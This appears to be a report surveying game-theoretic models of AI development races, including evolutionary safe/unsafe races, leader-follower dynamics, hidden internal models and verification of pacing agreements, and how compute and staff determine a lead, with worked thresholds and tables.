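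*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* applies the 2013 model to spying and concludes that AI espionage would probably increase the risk of disaster. Spying reveals how capable rivals are, helps laggards catch up and makes rivals more hostile. The essay cites the historian David Holloway's estimate that spying saved the Soviet bomb programme two to three years. Of these three effects, only the first is about knowing a rival's speed. In the model, a smaller lead makes the front-runner less safe only when capabilities are public, but greater hostility can raise the risk whatever developers know. Open disclosure also reveals capabilities but need not make rivals more hostile, so the case against spying is stronger than the case against disclosure.

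### Why agreements need information

The case for secrecy comes from models in which each developer chooses its safety level once and can't respond to what its rivals do. In these models, developers learn only how close the race is from information about each other's speed. If they can respond to each other, they can also use that information to make an agreement and notice when someone breaks it. Fudenberg and Koh study a game in which firms adjust their speed as they go, and restraint in that game is harder to sustain when rivals can see a firm's progress only after a delay.

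Armstrong and colleagues suggest that developers might keep their knowledge private when enmity or capability is high, but they note that secrecy can interfere with building trust. Since building trust is one of the ways they propose to reduce enmity, secrecy could undo some of its own benefit. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that secrecy makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

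An agreement to test also requires developers to know whether the others did their safety work, whereas the information that can make the race more dangerous in the 2013 model is about each other's capabilities. An inspector could in principle confirm that a developer had run its tests without revealing how advanced its system was, but this would be difficult in practice because the tests themselves measure what the system can do.

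The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the public and policymakers have limited knowledge of how most advanced models are developed and evaluated, especially models that companies use only internally, though it accepts that companies sometimes need to withhold information to protect trade secrets. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes ways for governments to check compliance with limits on research. They could gather intelligence on high-risk organisations, monitor scientific publications as the International Atomic Energy Agency does, and interview researchers, as inspectors may do under the Chemical Weapons Convention. All these methods could also reveal how close the race is.

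*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that verification slows a race during development but can destabilise the final stage, when a developer might break out and rush to finish first. The paper recommends combining verification with an arrangement to share the prize, so that a developer would gain less by rushing.

Developers might also share evidence that AI is becoming dangerous, which doesn't have to reveal who is ahead. But a rival may suspect that the warning is a trick to slow it down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* studies two laboratories that each receive private warnings and decide whether to disclose them. If a laboratory discloses selectively to make a danger look more severe, its rival has reason to distrust all the evidence it shares. A warning is most credible when the rival is nearly able to verify the evidence itself, so a laboratory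 that is far ahead may have the most trouble convincing others of a danger it sees first.

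## What if skipping the tests is itself what makes a developer faster?

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, each developer already has a capability when it decides how much to test. In another family of models, developers start out identical, and a developer becomes faster by skipping its tests. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presented the first version, and *To regulate or not* develops it further. Among later papers, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* puts the same race on networks of competitors, *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) adds rewards and penalties, and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) runs the race with human participants.

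### The race in rounds

Two developers must each complete a fixed amount of work to reach a prize. In each round, a developer chooses Safe or Unsafe. Safe costs money and moves the developer forward at speed 1. Unsafe costs nothing and is s times as fast, where s is greater than 1. If s is 1.5, work that takes a safe developer twelve months takes an unsafe one eight.

In each round, the two developers also divide the earnings from products already on the market in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish takes the whole prize, and if they tie, they split it.

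If someone detects that a developer is skipping tests, the developer earns nothing from the market in that round but keeps its progress. It may also suffer a disaster that wipes out all its gains, including the prize, while its rival loses nothing. The chance of disaster is d for a developer that skips tests in every round and half of d for one that skips them in half the rounds.

The model allows three strategies. A developer can always choose Safe, always choose Unsafe, or play conditionally, choosing Safe in the first round and then copying its rival's previous choice.

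### Evolutionary game theory

In Han and colleagues' model, developers copy each other instead of working out their best choice. Such copying is the central idea of evolutionary game theory, the study of populations in which strategies that earn more become more common. *Evolutionary game theory* (2023), an overview of the field, uses this AI race as one of its examples.

The population has 100 developers, who race in pairs. From time to time, one developer compares its average earnings with another's and may switch to the other's strategy. At the copying strength in the main example of *To regulate or not*, the developer switches half the time if the two earn the same and 73% of the time if the other earns 10 units more. Developers also try strategies at random, but so rarely that each new strategy either takes over the whole population or dies out before the next one appears.

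The outcome therefore depends on whether a lone safe developer is more likely to convert an unsafe population than a lone unsafe developer is to convert a safe one. In a large population, the safe strategy has the advantage if it earns more on average against a rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Game theorists call such a strategy risk-dominant. Below, "testing spreads" means that the safe strategy has this advantage.

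A hundred developers racing repeatedly are not much like a few companies pursuing one prize. The method makes more sense as a description of habits that form over many product launches, or as a way to choose among a game's equilibria.

### Two thresholds in a short race

In this model, a race is short when the prize is large compared with what developers earn from the market during the race. In the main example, the prize is 10,000 and the race lasts 100 rounds, so the prize is worth 100 per round, while the market is worth only 4 per round. In such a race, market earnings and the cost of safety hardly matter.

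The model compares average earnings per round. An unsafe winner finishes in fewer rounds, so its prize counts s times as much. With the prize per round set at 1, the payoffs are as follows:

- Two safe developers get 1/2 each.
- A safe developer that meets an unsafe one gets 0.
- An unsafe developer that meets a safe one gets (1 − d)s.
- Two unsafe developers get (1 − d)s ÷ 2 each.

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when 1/2 > (1 − d)s ÷ 2, which gives

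d > 1 − 1/s.

Testing spreads when the two safe payoffs add up to more than the two unsafe ones. That requires 1/2 > 3(1 − d)s ÷ 2, or

d > 1 − 1/(3s).

Both results match the published ones. At a speed multiple of 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Adding back the example's market earnings and safety costs changes only the second threshold, to 77%.

| Chance of disaster | Safe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Unsafe against Unsafe |
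|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 0 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 60% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 70% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

At a risk of 60%, developers skip their tests and get 0.30 each, although they could have got 0.50 each by testing. *To regulate or not* calls the range between the two thresholds the dilemma zone. For the short race, the paper recommends rules that enforce safety only in this zone.

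The 70% row shows how copying differs from calculation. Both developers testing is a Nash equilibrium, because one that stopped testing would see its payoff fall from 0.50 to 0.45. But testing does not spread through copying, because an unsafe developer averages 0.34 across safe and unsafe rivals, while a safe one averages 0.25. At 90%, testing does spread. Both developers skipping tests is still a Nash equilibrium, though, because one that began to test alone would get nothing.

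In simulations by Han and colleagues, when the risk is 75%, everyone in the population follows the always-unsafe strategy 81% of the time. When the risk is 90%, that share falls to about zero, and the population spends half its time with everyone following the always-safe strategy and half with everyone following the conditional one.

The lower threshold, 1 − 1/s, is the share of a safe developer's schedule spent on safety work. If tests take one month in twelve, both developers gain by testing when the risk of disaster is above one in twelve, or about 8%. This is because, in the model, a prize that arrives in two thirds of the time is worth 1.5 times as much. If the prize were worth the same whenever it came, two safe developers would do better than two unsafe ones at any level of risk, and the upper threshold would be 67% whatever the speed multiple.

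*To regulate or not* warns that below the lower threshold, safety rules would destroy the gains from quick innovation. But those gains go to the developers, and people outside the race might well prefer the rules if the chance of disaster is 20%.

Detection changes neither threshold, because a developer caught skipping the tests loses one round's market earnings but keeps its progress toward the prize. Adding developers raises the risk above which testing spreads, to 88% with three developers and 94% with five, but leaves the lower threshold at 33%. The upper threshold rises because a larger group is more likely to include someone who skips the tests, and that developer wins.

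### Why a long race is different

In a long race, market earnings outweigh the prize. With the same example values and no detection, the payoffs per round before any disaster match those of the two-company game in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Each company earns 1.0 if both are safe and 2.0 if both are unsafe. If only one is unsafe, it earns 2.4 and the safe one earns 0.6.

As in that game, two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when the risk exceeds 50%. The speed multiple doesn't affect this figure, because two equally fast developers split the market evenly at any speed, so skipping tests saves them only the cost of testing. If developers had to either always test or never test, testing would spread at risks above 64%, so there would again be a dilemma at risks between 50% and 64%.

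The conditional strategy removes the incentive to skip tests. At a risk of 55%, two conditional developers both test throughout and earn 1.00 a round. An unsafe developer that meets a conditional one has a single good round. Its rival then skips tests too, and the unsafe developer's earnings settle at 0.90 a round, less than it would have earned by testing. The conditional developer does poorly in that first round, but this is only one round among many thousands.

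In a short race, the unsafe developer wins because it pulls ahead in the first round. Both developers then move at the same speed, so the conditional developer never catches up. Han and colleagues conclude that claims that human-level AI is imminent could themselves speed up the race and reduce precautions, because developers who believe them will expect a short race.

The published figures overstate the strength of the conditional strategy. According to *To regulate or not*, it spreads against the unsafe strategy at any risk above 25% in this example. That calculation leaves out the conditional developer's own chance of disaster. Against an unsafe rival, the conditional developer skips tests in every round but the first, so under the model's rule it should face almost the full risk. With that risk included, the conditional strategy spreads only when the risk is above 50%, the same range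 in which both developers gain by testing.

A developer can copy its rival's last move only if it can see whether the rival tested. When everyone tests, conditional and always-safe developers behave identically and earn the same, so the population can drift towards always-safe developers. An unsafe newcomer can then exploit them.

In the model's long race, pressure for safety can also do harm. Suppose the chance of disaster is only 10% and inspectors catch unsafe work in half of all rounds. Two unsafe developers would earn 1.35 each and two safe ones 1.00. Testing spreads anyway, because a safe developer takes the whole market whenever inspectors catch its rival. *To regulate or not* recommends less monitoring in such cases, so that developers take more risks. It makes the same recommendation for moderate risks with little monitoring, but that case depends on the conditional strategy spreading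 below 50% and largely disappears when the missing risk is included. The first case remains, provided that nobody outside the race bears any of the damage.

### When the disaster spares the rival

*To regulate or not* also considers a version where a disaster wipes out some or all of the safe rival's earnings, and finds that both short-race thresholds stay the same. In this model, a safe developer that meets an unsafe one gets no prize, even if disaster then strikes the winner, so it has almost no earnings to lose in a shared disaster.

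This is strange if a disaster is supposed to ruin only the risk-taker. If an accident destroyed only one developer's gains, the other could still finish. Suppose that it does, and that each unsafe developer's risk is independent. A safe developer with an unsafe rival now gets d, the chance that the rival fails. Two unsafe developers get (1 − d²)s ÷ 2 each, because a lone survivor takes the whole prize. At a speed multiple of 1.5, the thresholds become 58% and 59%, which leaves almost no dilemma.

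Suppose instead that a disaster at either developer ruins both. Two unsafe developers keep their gains only if both avoid disaster, so each gets (1 − d)²s ÷ 2, and a safe developer with an unsafe rival again gets 0.

| What a disaster does | Both gain by testing above | Testing spreads above |
|---|---|---|
| Published payoffs, with or without harm to a safe rival | 33% | 78% |
| Ruins the risk-taker, and a surviving rival can take the prize | 58% | 59% |
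| Ruins both developers, whoever caused it | 18% | 71% |

A shared disaster therefore creates a wide range of risk levels at which developers skip tests and all end up worse off. If the disaster hits only the developer that took the risk, and its rival can profit from it, competition rewards caution. In the long race, the risk level at which always-safe developers spread rises from 64% to 74% when the disaster is shared, because they then lose market earnings when a careless rival fails.

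### Does skipping tests save time?

All these results depend on s being greater than 1. *To regulate or not* treats s as a free parameter, and 1.5 is an example rather than a measurement. In this model, developers still skip tests even if the true value is only slightly above 1.

As s approaches 1, the lower threshold falls to 0 but the upper one falls only to 67%. At exactly 1, a developer that skips its tests ties with a safe rival, and testing spreads at any risk. The jump comes from the contest function, under which the fastest developer always wins the short race, so one that gained a single day by skipping its tests would take the entire prize. If each developer's chance of winning were proportional to its speed, and the rest of the calculation stayed the same, the upper threshold would also fall towards 0.

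| Speed multiple | Both gain by testing above | Testing spreads above, if the fastest always wins | Testing spreads above, if the chance of winning is proportional to speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1% | 67% | 1% |
| 1.1 | 9% | 70% | 13% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 78% | 45% |
| 2 | 50% | 83% | 64% |

Shorter tests would therefore help a good deal in a race that involves luck, but much less in one the fastest developer is certain to win.

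Some critics doubt that careless developers get ahead at all. Safety work can make a product more reliable, and a reliable product may reach customers sooner. That would put s below 1, in which case the safe developer wins the prize and testing spreads at any level of risk. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay arguing that AI will follow the pattern of earlier technologies, offers self-driving cars as evidence. Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture, leads the industry in safety outcomes. Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively, had worse outcomes, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax about safety. The essay argues that safety helped cause these results, though it leaves open how much Tesla's aggressive approach will hurt the company.

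Four companies are too few to separate the effect of safety from that of money or technical skill. The Cruise case also supports a narrower claim than the critics need, since Cruise may well have moved faster by taking risks until regulators stopped it. The model does understate the penalty for being caught. A developer in the model loses one round's earnings, whereas Cruise lost the right to operate in California. Exclusion from the race works like a disaster that ruins only the risk-taker and leaves the prize to its rival. On the calculation above, testing would then spread once the combined chance of disaster and exclusion passed 59%, compared with 78% in the published model. *To regulate or not* acknowledges this gap in the model and notes that detected unsafe behaviour might lengthen the race.

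The Knight First Amendment Institute essay also gives counterexamples. Steamboat operators, mines, meatpackers and garment factories all competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them pay for the harm. Pressure from TikTok pushed social media companies to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and they arguably gave safety too little weight. The essay's explanation is that people can trace a crash to the car that caused it, but the harms of a content feed are hard to attribute to anyone. By that reasoning, safety is profitable when customers and regulators can see its absence. A developer that skips tests on a system it uses only internally would face little of this pressure. The essay is also more about how companies deploy AI than how they develop it.

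These cases don't show how many months testing added to anyone's schedule, which is what s measures. Knowing how long the tests took wouldn't be enough either. A test that runs while engineers continue with other work uses compute and staff time without delaying the release, and a fault that emerges after release can cause a longer delay than the test that would have caught it. Estimating s requires comparing the finishing dates with and without the tests, including time lost to repairs and forced stops. The difference could be large for one kind of test and negative for another.

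## Who cuts safety first, the leader or the follower?

Developers that start level, as in Han and colleagues' model, all face the same decision. A head start changes that, because the leader has more to lose from a disaster than the follower. Most models predict that the follower skips safety tests first. They differ on whether a follower that is very far behind still takes risks, and on whether a longer lead makes the leader more careful.

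### How a head start changes the risk threshold

The following example is original to this report. As in the earlier logit calculation, each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds of winning by about 1.08 (here exactly e^0.075), and the tests take three months. But the loser now gets 1 instead of nothing, and the winner gets 4. If there is a disaster, both get 0. One developer decides whether to skip the tests, while its rival always runs them.

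Let P be the developer's chance of winning if it runs the tests, and Q its chance if it skips them. Testing is worth 1 + 3P, and skipping is worth 1 + 3Q before any disaster, so the risk threshold is

1 − (1 + 3P) ÷ (1 + 3Q).

For two level developers, skipping the tests raises the expected payoff from 2.50 to 2.67 before any disaster, so the risk threshold is 6.3%.

| Gap between the developers | Leader's chance of winning, with tests and without | Leader's risk threshold | Follower's chance of winning, with tests and without | Follower's risk threshold |
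|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50%, 56% | 6.3% | 50%, 56% | 6.3% |
| 12 months | 71%, 75% | 4.0% | 29%, 34% | 7.2% |
| 24 months | 86%, 88% | 2.1% | 14%, 17% | 5.9% |
| 36 months | 94%, 95% | 0.9% | 6%, 8% | 3.6% |

Skipping the tests multiplies either developer's odds of winning by 1.25. At a gap of 12 months, this raises the leader's chance of winning by 4.4 percentage points and the follower's by 4.8, which is almost the same gain. But the leader expects a payoff of 3.13 if it tests, compared with 1.87 for the follower. The leader would therefore lose much more in a disaster, so a smaller risk is enough to deter it from skipping the tests.

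The follower's threshold peaks when it is about 11 months behind and falls as the gap widens further, because skipping the tests then does little to improve its chance of winning. When the follower is 36 months behind, skipping them adds only 1.5 percentage points to that chance, which is worth about 0.04. A disaster would still take away the loser's payoff of 1, which makes up most of what the follower expects to get.

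This last result holds only if the loser gets some payoff. If the loser got nothing, the follower's threshold would keep rising as it fell further behind, from 10% in a level race to 14% at 12 months, 17% at 24 months and 19% at 36 months. The follower would never become cautious, because a disaster would take away only its small chance of winning.

The results change a little when both developers choose whether to test. Suppose each untested system adds its own independent chance of disaster, whoever wins. At a gap of 12 months, a follower that skips its tests cuts the lead to 9 months, which raises the leader's threshold from 4.0% to 4.6%. Both developers skip their tests if the added risk is below 4.6%, only the follower skips them if it is between 4.6% and 7.2%, and both test if it is above 7.2%.

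A gap can therefore make the race safer or more dangerous. If the tests prevent a 5% chance of disaster, two evenly matched developers both skip them and face a total risk of nearly 10%. With a 12-month gap, only the follower skips them, and the risk is 5%. If the tests prevent a 7% chance of disaster, two evenly matched developers both run them, but a follower 12 months behind still skips them. The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* also suggests that fear of falling behind can cause unsafe choices.

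### Which gaps are most dangerous?

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 working paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, compares even and uneven races between two states developing a risky technology, such as an AI weapon. The danger depends on how much each state knows, how much safety it must give up for performance, and how hostile the states are to each other.

Each of the two states has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which both can see. In every period, a state has a fixed chance of moving up a level. It can wait or deploy any version of the technology that its knowledge allows. More advanced versions give a state a better chance of winning the race, but it understands its older versions better, so deploying one of those carries less risk of disaster. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without risking disaster. Waiting takes the place of safety work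 in this model, since a state that waits long enough will learn to deploy safely.

The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, where e is the enmity, and both get −1 in a disaster. Enmity is on the same scale as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. The other important number is p, the chance that an attempt with the most basic version ends the race, either in victory or in disaster.

If both states are at level 2 and both wait, each wins half the time, so each expects a loss of e/2. An attempt with the basic version has probability p of ending the race and avoiding that loss, but it also carries a small risk of disaster. Waiting is stable only if p × e/2 is no greater than that risk, which matches the condition in *Safety Not Guaranteed* for a race without any danger.

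If a follower at level 1 has little hope of catching up, its expected loss is closer to e than to e/2, so it has more reason to gamble. But the basic version is the best it can build, and it doesn't yet understand that version well, so its risk of disaster is higher than the leader's would be with the same version. It gambles roughly when p × e exceeds this risk.

One of the paper's examples sets the risk of disaster at 11% for an attempt at the limit of a state's knowledge and 1% for an attempt one level below. Each state has a 1% chance of progress per period. The table shows the model's solution for these values with p at 13%, near the middle of the range they allow. Where there are several equilibria, it shows the safest, as the paper does.

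| Enmity | Total risk of disaster, one state a level behind | Total risk of disaster, both at level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.17 | 4% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 7% |
| 0.95 | 44% | 7% |

At an enmity of 0.95, the follower deploys at once, although each attempt has an 11% chance of causing a disaster and only a 2% chance of winning. It accepts these odds because losing is almost as bad for it as a disaster. If it caught up, it could use the same basic version at a risk of 1%, and the total risk would fall from 44% to 7%. In this example, the follower starts to take this risk when enmity passes about 0.86.

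At lower enmity, the follower waits. The paper finds that a level race is then more dangerous than one with a gap, but in this example the difference is noticeable only when enmity is between about 0.15 and 0.18. In that range, the leader also waits while it is ahead, and the danger begins only if the follower catches up. Above that range, the leader deploys its safer version with or without a gap, so the gap hardly changes the total risk.

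The most dangerous follower is therefore hostile and close enough to have a real chance. The paper compares this follower to a runner near the end of a race. Runners who are neck and neck might win honestly and would risk being caught if they cheated. Those far behind accept defeat. A runner who is only somewhat behind can still win, but only by cheating. In the model, a follower is far behind when its basic technology seldom works, so p is small.

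A reckless follower can also make the leader less careful. A quick win ends the race before the follower can cause a disaster, which gives the leader another reason to deploy early. This motive disappears when a disaster harms only the state that causes it. The paper's numerical examples show the same general pattern in that case, because each state still wants to win.

Making the technology safer can increase the total risk, because states may respond by using more dangerous versions. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, both states deploy their most advanced version immediately if its risk is below about 17%. Just above that level, the follower waits, and the leader uses its safer version. At around 20%, the leader starts to wait as well. Solving the example for a race with one state behind shows that if research lowers the risk of the most advanced versions from 22% to 16%, the total risk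 rises from about 4% to 17%. Further improvements would reduce the total risk, because the states would already be using their most dangerous versions.

In this example, the follower is more cautious than the leader because it doesn't dislike losing enough to take a large risk for a modest chance of winning. The prediction that the follower cuts safety first depends on the follower having a strong reason to fear the leader's victory.

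Stafford and colleagues note that other countries could, in principle, help a frustrated follower catch up, so that it no longer needed to gamble, or help the leader get so far ahead that the follower gave up. They warn against applying either approach too generally and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. In their model, higher enmity never reduces the risk, whereas the effect of closing a gap depends on other conditions. Helping a weak follower could make it capable and the race more dangerous.

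### A front-runner that pauses while the follower races

The two states in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* each choose once between racing to build superintelligence and temporarily pausing development for safety work. Superintelligence here means AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all economically relevant work. A state can still win after pausing, and if both pause, one of them eventually builds superintelligence safely.

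A front-runner with a capability lead of Δ wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

if both make the same choice. Here e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), and σ measures how much luck is involved. The paper describes σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But one of the two states always wins under this formula, so σ really represents uncertainty about who will win.

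The paper bases the 15% chance that a racing state's victory ends in disaster on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. It then derives how large C, the cost of a disaster relative to a safe win, must be before each state would rather pause. If the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1, the rules are:

- When the rival pauses, a state also pauses if C is at least 5.2 times the rival's chance of winning, minus 1.
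- When the rival races, a state pauses if C is at least 19.7 times the rival's chance of winning, minus 1.

Here, the rival's chance means its chance when both states make the same choice. A front-runner has a weak rival, so the threat of a less severe disaster is enough to make it pause. Applying the two rules to leads of four sizes gives the following ranges of C.

| Front-runner's lead | Both race | Both race or both pause | Only the front-runner pauses | Both pause |
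|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |
| 0.3 | Never | Never | Below 3.9 | Above 3.9 |

The paper calls these regions Preemption, Trust, Subversion and Safe Harmony. In the Trust region, each state pauses if it expects the other to, so the outcome depends on whether they can reassure each other. In the Subversion region, only the follower cuts safety. The front-runner is likely enough to win that it pauses to avoid the risk, while the follower races to exploit the pause.

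Subversion first appears at a lead of about 0.13, slightly less than the 0.15 that a state gains by racing. With a smaller lead, a racing follower could overtake a leader that paused, so the leader pauses only if a disaster would be harmful enough that the follower would pause too.

The paper says that the temptation to cut corners is greatest when the states are level. Its formulas partly support this, since a race at parity remains possible for any cost of disaster, C, up to 8.9. But at parity both states could also agree to pause once C passes 1.6. With a lead of 0.13, they are certain to race until C reaches 3.1, because the follower would break any agreement. An agreement is therefore hardest to sustain when the gap is small but not zero.

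In the moratorium model, the further a follower falls behind, the worse a disaster must be before it pauses. The worked example above gives the opposite result because the two models make different assumptions about a loser's untested system. In the moratorium model, only the winner can cause a disaster, so a follower with almost no chance of winning also has almost no chance of causing one, and it risks very little by racing.

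Suppose instead that a racing follower adds a 15% chance of disaster whoever wins, and that the front-runner pauses. With the same payoffs and a lead of 0.3, the follower would pause once C passed 0.7, compared with 3.9 in the published model. At a lead of 0.5, it would pause once C passed 0.1, compared with 4.1. The danger from distant followers therefore depends on whether an AI system can cause a disaster before its developer wins, or after another developer has won. According to the paper, a loser might continue development after the race, which would make it more realistic to assume that a racing follower adds risk even if it loses.

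The paper also argues that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes. C is the harm from a disaster relative to the benefit of winning, so greater fear raises C only if the expected benefit hasn't risen as fast. The cited evidence does not measure that benefit.

### When the leader can wait for the follower

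In Fudenberg and Koh's game, two firms each choose a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and can change it at any moment. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms face a hazard, the chance of disaster per unit of time, which may increase with distance from the threshold.

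Only the more advanced firm's capability affects the hazard. A follower that stays behind adds no danger directly, however fast it races, but its speed puts pressure on the leader. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by contrast, the main danger is the follower's own ignorance.

A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. In the main example, each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit at a rate of 2, each unit of its rival's capability lowers it at a rate of 1, and the safety threshold rises at speed 1/2. These numbers determine two cutoffs.

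If both firms race instead of pacing (keeping to the safety speed), each develops faster by 0.5. A firm's own extra speed raises its profit growth by 1, and its rival's lowers it by 0.5, for a net gain of 0.5. Both firms prefer pacing only if the hazard outweighs this gain.

If a firm's rival will race regardless, the firm gives up growth of 1 by slowing to the safety speed and gets no slowdown in return. Slowing down alone is worthwhile only if it avoids a hazard of more than 1.0.

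When the hazard changes with distance, Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety threshold worth the same amount. Their Theorem 1 then gives three regions:

- Below 0.5, both firms racing is an equilibrium, and two level firms at the safety threshold can't sustain pacing forever.
- From 0.5 to 1.0, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
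- Above 1.0, pacing is an equilibrium, and always racing is not.

The theorem covers strategies that depend only on the firms' current capabilities and the safety threshold. Fudenberg and Koh also show that the threat of a permanent race can sustain pacing in the middle region, provided the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff. Each firm then keeps to the safety speed because deviating from it would start the race.

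Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs when the hazard is constant. If the safety threshold rose at a speed of 0.9, they would drop to 0.1 and 0.2. More patient firms also have more reason to pace themselves when the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, because they give more weight to dangers they would reach later in a race.

Under the pacing strategy, the follower races until it catches up, and the leader chooses its best response. If the leader is at the safety threshold, it may slow to the safety speed. If it is somewhat above the threshold, it may pause until either the threshold or the follower catches up with the leader. Once the firms are level, they pace together. A leader far above the threshold keeps racing, because its existing systems remain dangerous during a pause and the wait would be too long to be worthwhile.

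Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle region with an effective hazard of 0.9. The leader is at the safety threshold with a capability of 0.20, and the follower is at 0.10. If the follower will race forever, slowing down until the follower catches up is worth 0.3396 to the leader, measured against the leader's initial rate of profit. Racing immediately is worth 0.3448, only about 1.5% more, so the leader races.

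If the follower will instead pace once it has caught up, the same slowdown is worth about 0.370 by the paper's formula. The leader then slows down, even though the hazard and the gap are unchanged. Its choice depends on how it expects the follower to behave when they are level, so a follower could make the leader safer by committing to restraint in advance.

A larger lead makes this leader less willing to slow down. In the same example, slowing down is worth 0.353 with a lead of 0.2 and 0.344 with a lead of 0.3, just below the value of racing. The leader gains from slowing down only when both firms are pacing, and a larger lead delays that moment. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a front-runner does all its safety work once its lead is large enough, because a large lead guarantees victory and further speed has no value. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finish line, so a firm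 always earns more by getting further ahead.

The reversal doesn't apply when the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff. In that region, a leader at the safety threshold paces no matter how far ahead it is, because it values avoiding the danger more than staying ahead.

### What happens when new models are hidden

AI developers use models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not see their progress. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between developing and deploying a capability. Until deployment, the rival cannot see the capability, and it produces neither profit nor danger.

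A firm can then break an agreement to pace itself by racing in secret for the length of the lag. When its rival finds out and starts racing too, both move at the same top speed, so the rival never closes the gap. A longer lag gives the cheater a larger permanent lead, which makes cheating more attractive.

In the middle region, if the hazard always stays below the upper cutoff, pacing can survive only if the lag is within a limit. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever deployed systems are above the safety threshold, and the other values are the same as in the example. The formula for the value of cheating then gives a limit of about 0.61 units of time, long enough to build a hidden lead of 0.30. At a hazard of 0.6, the limit drops to 0.09. The unit of time is arbitrary, so these limits can't be converted into months, but firms need to detect cheating much sooner when the hazard is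 lower.

Transparency about internal models matters most at intermediate levels of danger. Above the upper cutoff, firms keep pacing however long the lag, because each would hold back even if its rival raced. Below the lower cutoff, both firms prefer to race, so prompt disclosure doesn't help. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator track their internal progress, since this would shorten the lag.

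The effect of transparency is less straightforward when firms can't restart after stopping. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that very slow detection can then trap both firms in a race that ends in certain disaster, because neither learns soon enough that the other has stopped. But at intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can make matters worse, because a firm that would have stopped unconditionally may now prefer to wait until it sees its rival stop. Stopping early becomes an equilibrium again only when detection is faster still.

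### The same top speed for both firms

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* assumes that both firms have the same top speed, so one firm can be ahead of the other, but the model doesn't cover differences in compute. When the leader pauses, the follower always closes the gap at the same rate.

The leader would have to wait longer for a follower with less compute to catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers a follower six months behind a leader that stops development completely. In the main scenario, where the follower has less compute than the leader, it needs 12 months to catch up. It initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, and this source disappears as the gap closes. With as much compute as the leader, the follower would need only 4.4 months.

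These figures come from an illustrative scenario, not measurements of any real country, but they show why a gap in months can't fully describe a follower. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a shorter wait would make the leader more willing to slow down if it expected the follower to pace afterwards. If it expected the follower to keep racing, the compute that shortens the wait would make pausing more dangerous, because the follower could catch up sooner and then pull ahead.

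## How do compute and staff, and their division among developers, move the threshold?

Compute affects how quickly a follower catches up, as in Gan's scenario, and compute and staff both help determine how large the lead is. Armstrong and colleagues' model and its direct descendants don't separate compute from staff. Bova and colleagues, for example, treat capability as a single number for how fast a firm can develop AI given its "talent, money, and other resources". Predicting the effect of gaining chips or losing engineers requires a rule for converting each into capability.

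### From compute and staff to a lead

Suppose, using a formula invented for illustration, that a developer's capability is half the natural logarithm of its compute plus half the natural logarithm of its staff. Doubling either compute or staff then adds about 0.35 to capability. Suppose also that enmity is 0.5 and that full safety reduces capability by one unit. Under Armstrong and colleagues' rule, the leader's safety level is then its lead in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

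| Leader's compute, relative to its rival's | Leader's staff, relative to its rival's | Lead | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Equal | 0.35 | 0.69 | 31% |
| 4 times | Equal | 0.69 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 times | Half | 0 | 0 | 100% |

If both developers have equal staff, the leader tests in full once it has about 2.7 times its rival's compute, or 73% of their combined compute. If enmity were 0.25, it would need about 1.6 times its rival's compute, or 62% of the total.

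In the bottom row, one developer has twice the chips and the other has twice the staff. These advantages cancel out, so the race is level and neither developer does any safety work. Someone who counted only chips would think this race had a clear leader.

### When levelling removes the lead

Suppose two developers have equal staff and five units of compute between them, four held by the leader and one by the follower. The leader tests in full. If a regulator moves one unit to the follower, the lead drops to 0.20 and the leader's safety level to 0.41. If the regulator divides the compute equally, the safety level drops to 0. Total compute stays the same, but the leader loses the advantage that allowed it to test and still win.

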